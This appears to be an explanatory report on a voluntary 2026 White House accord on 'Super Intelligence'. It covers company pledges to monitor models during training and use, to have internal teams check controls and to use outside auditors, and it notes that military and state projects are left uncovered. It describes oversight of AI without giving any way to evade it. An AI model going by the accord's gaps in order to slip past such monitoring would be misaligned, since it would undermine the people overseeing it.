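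The AI companies that sceptics expect to resist regulation were asking for a slower pace, but the United States and China, the two governments that could have enforced one, refused. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

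On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its text. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, work with an outside auditor, and have a committee of directors oversee the process. They also said it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later.

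The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up Trump's terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Microsoft and Palantir, which both supply the Pentagon, had executives at the White House that day, but neither company signed, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

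The accord's duties apply to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". The wording makes no exception for military customers, so a signatory that trained a model for the Pentagon should apply the same controls. But Trump accepted no such controls for the government's own projects. The companies also promised that their models would not hack into systems "in unintended ways", which does not rule out the deliberate hacking that armed forces want.

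Trump's executive order of the same day applies to the Pentagon, but it changes only terminology and doesn't limit what anyone may build. Federal agencies must call the technology "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term, which could matter if Congress ever limited "Super Intelligence" by name.

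| Text | Companies' military work | The state's own projects |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" statement | Only if a later agreement covers it | Only if a later agreement covers them |
| Amodei's September essay | Partly, through evaluators inside companies | Only through an agreement between governments |
| White House accord | Yes, by its wording, but voluntarily | No |
| Executive order of 29 September | No | Only the words officials use |

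If Congress enacted the accord as written, its duties would become binding on companies but not on a military AGI project. To cover both, Congress would have to extend the duties beyond "every company" to include federal agencies, and find auditors to whom the Pentagon would give access.
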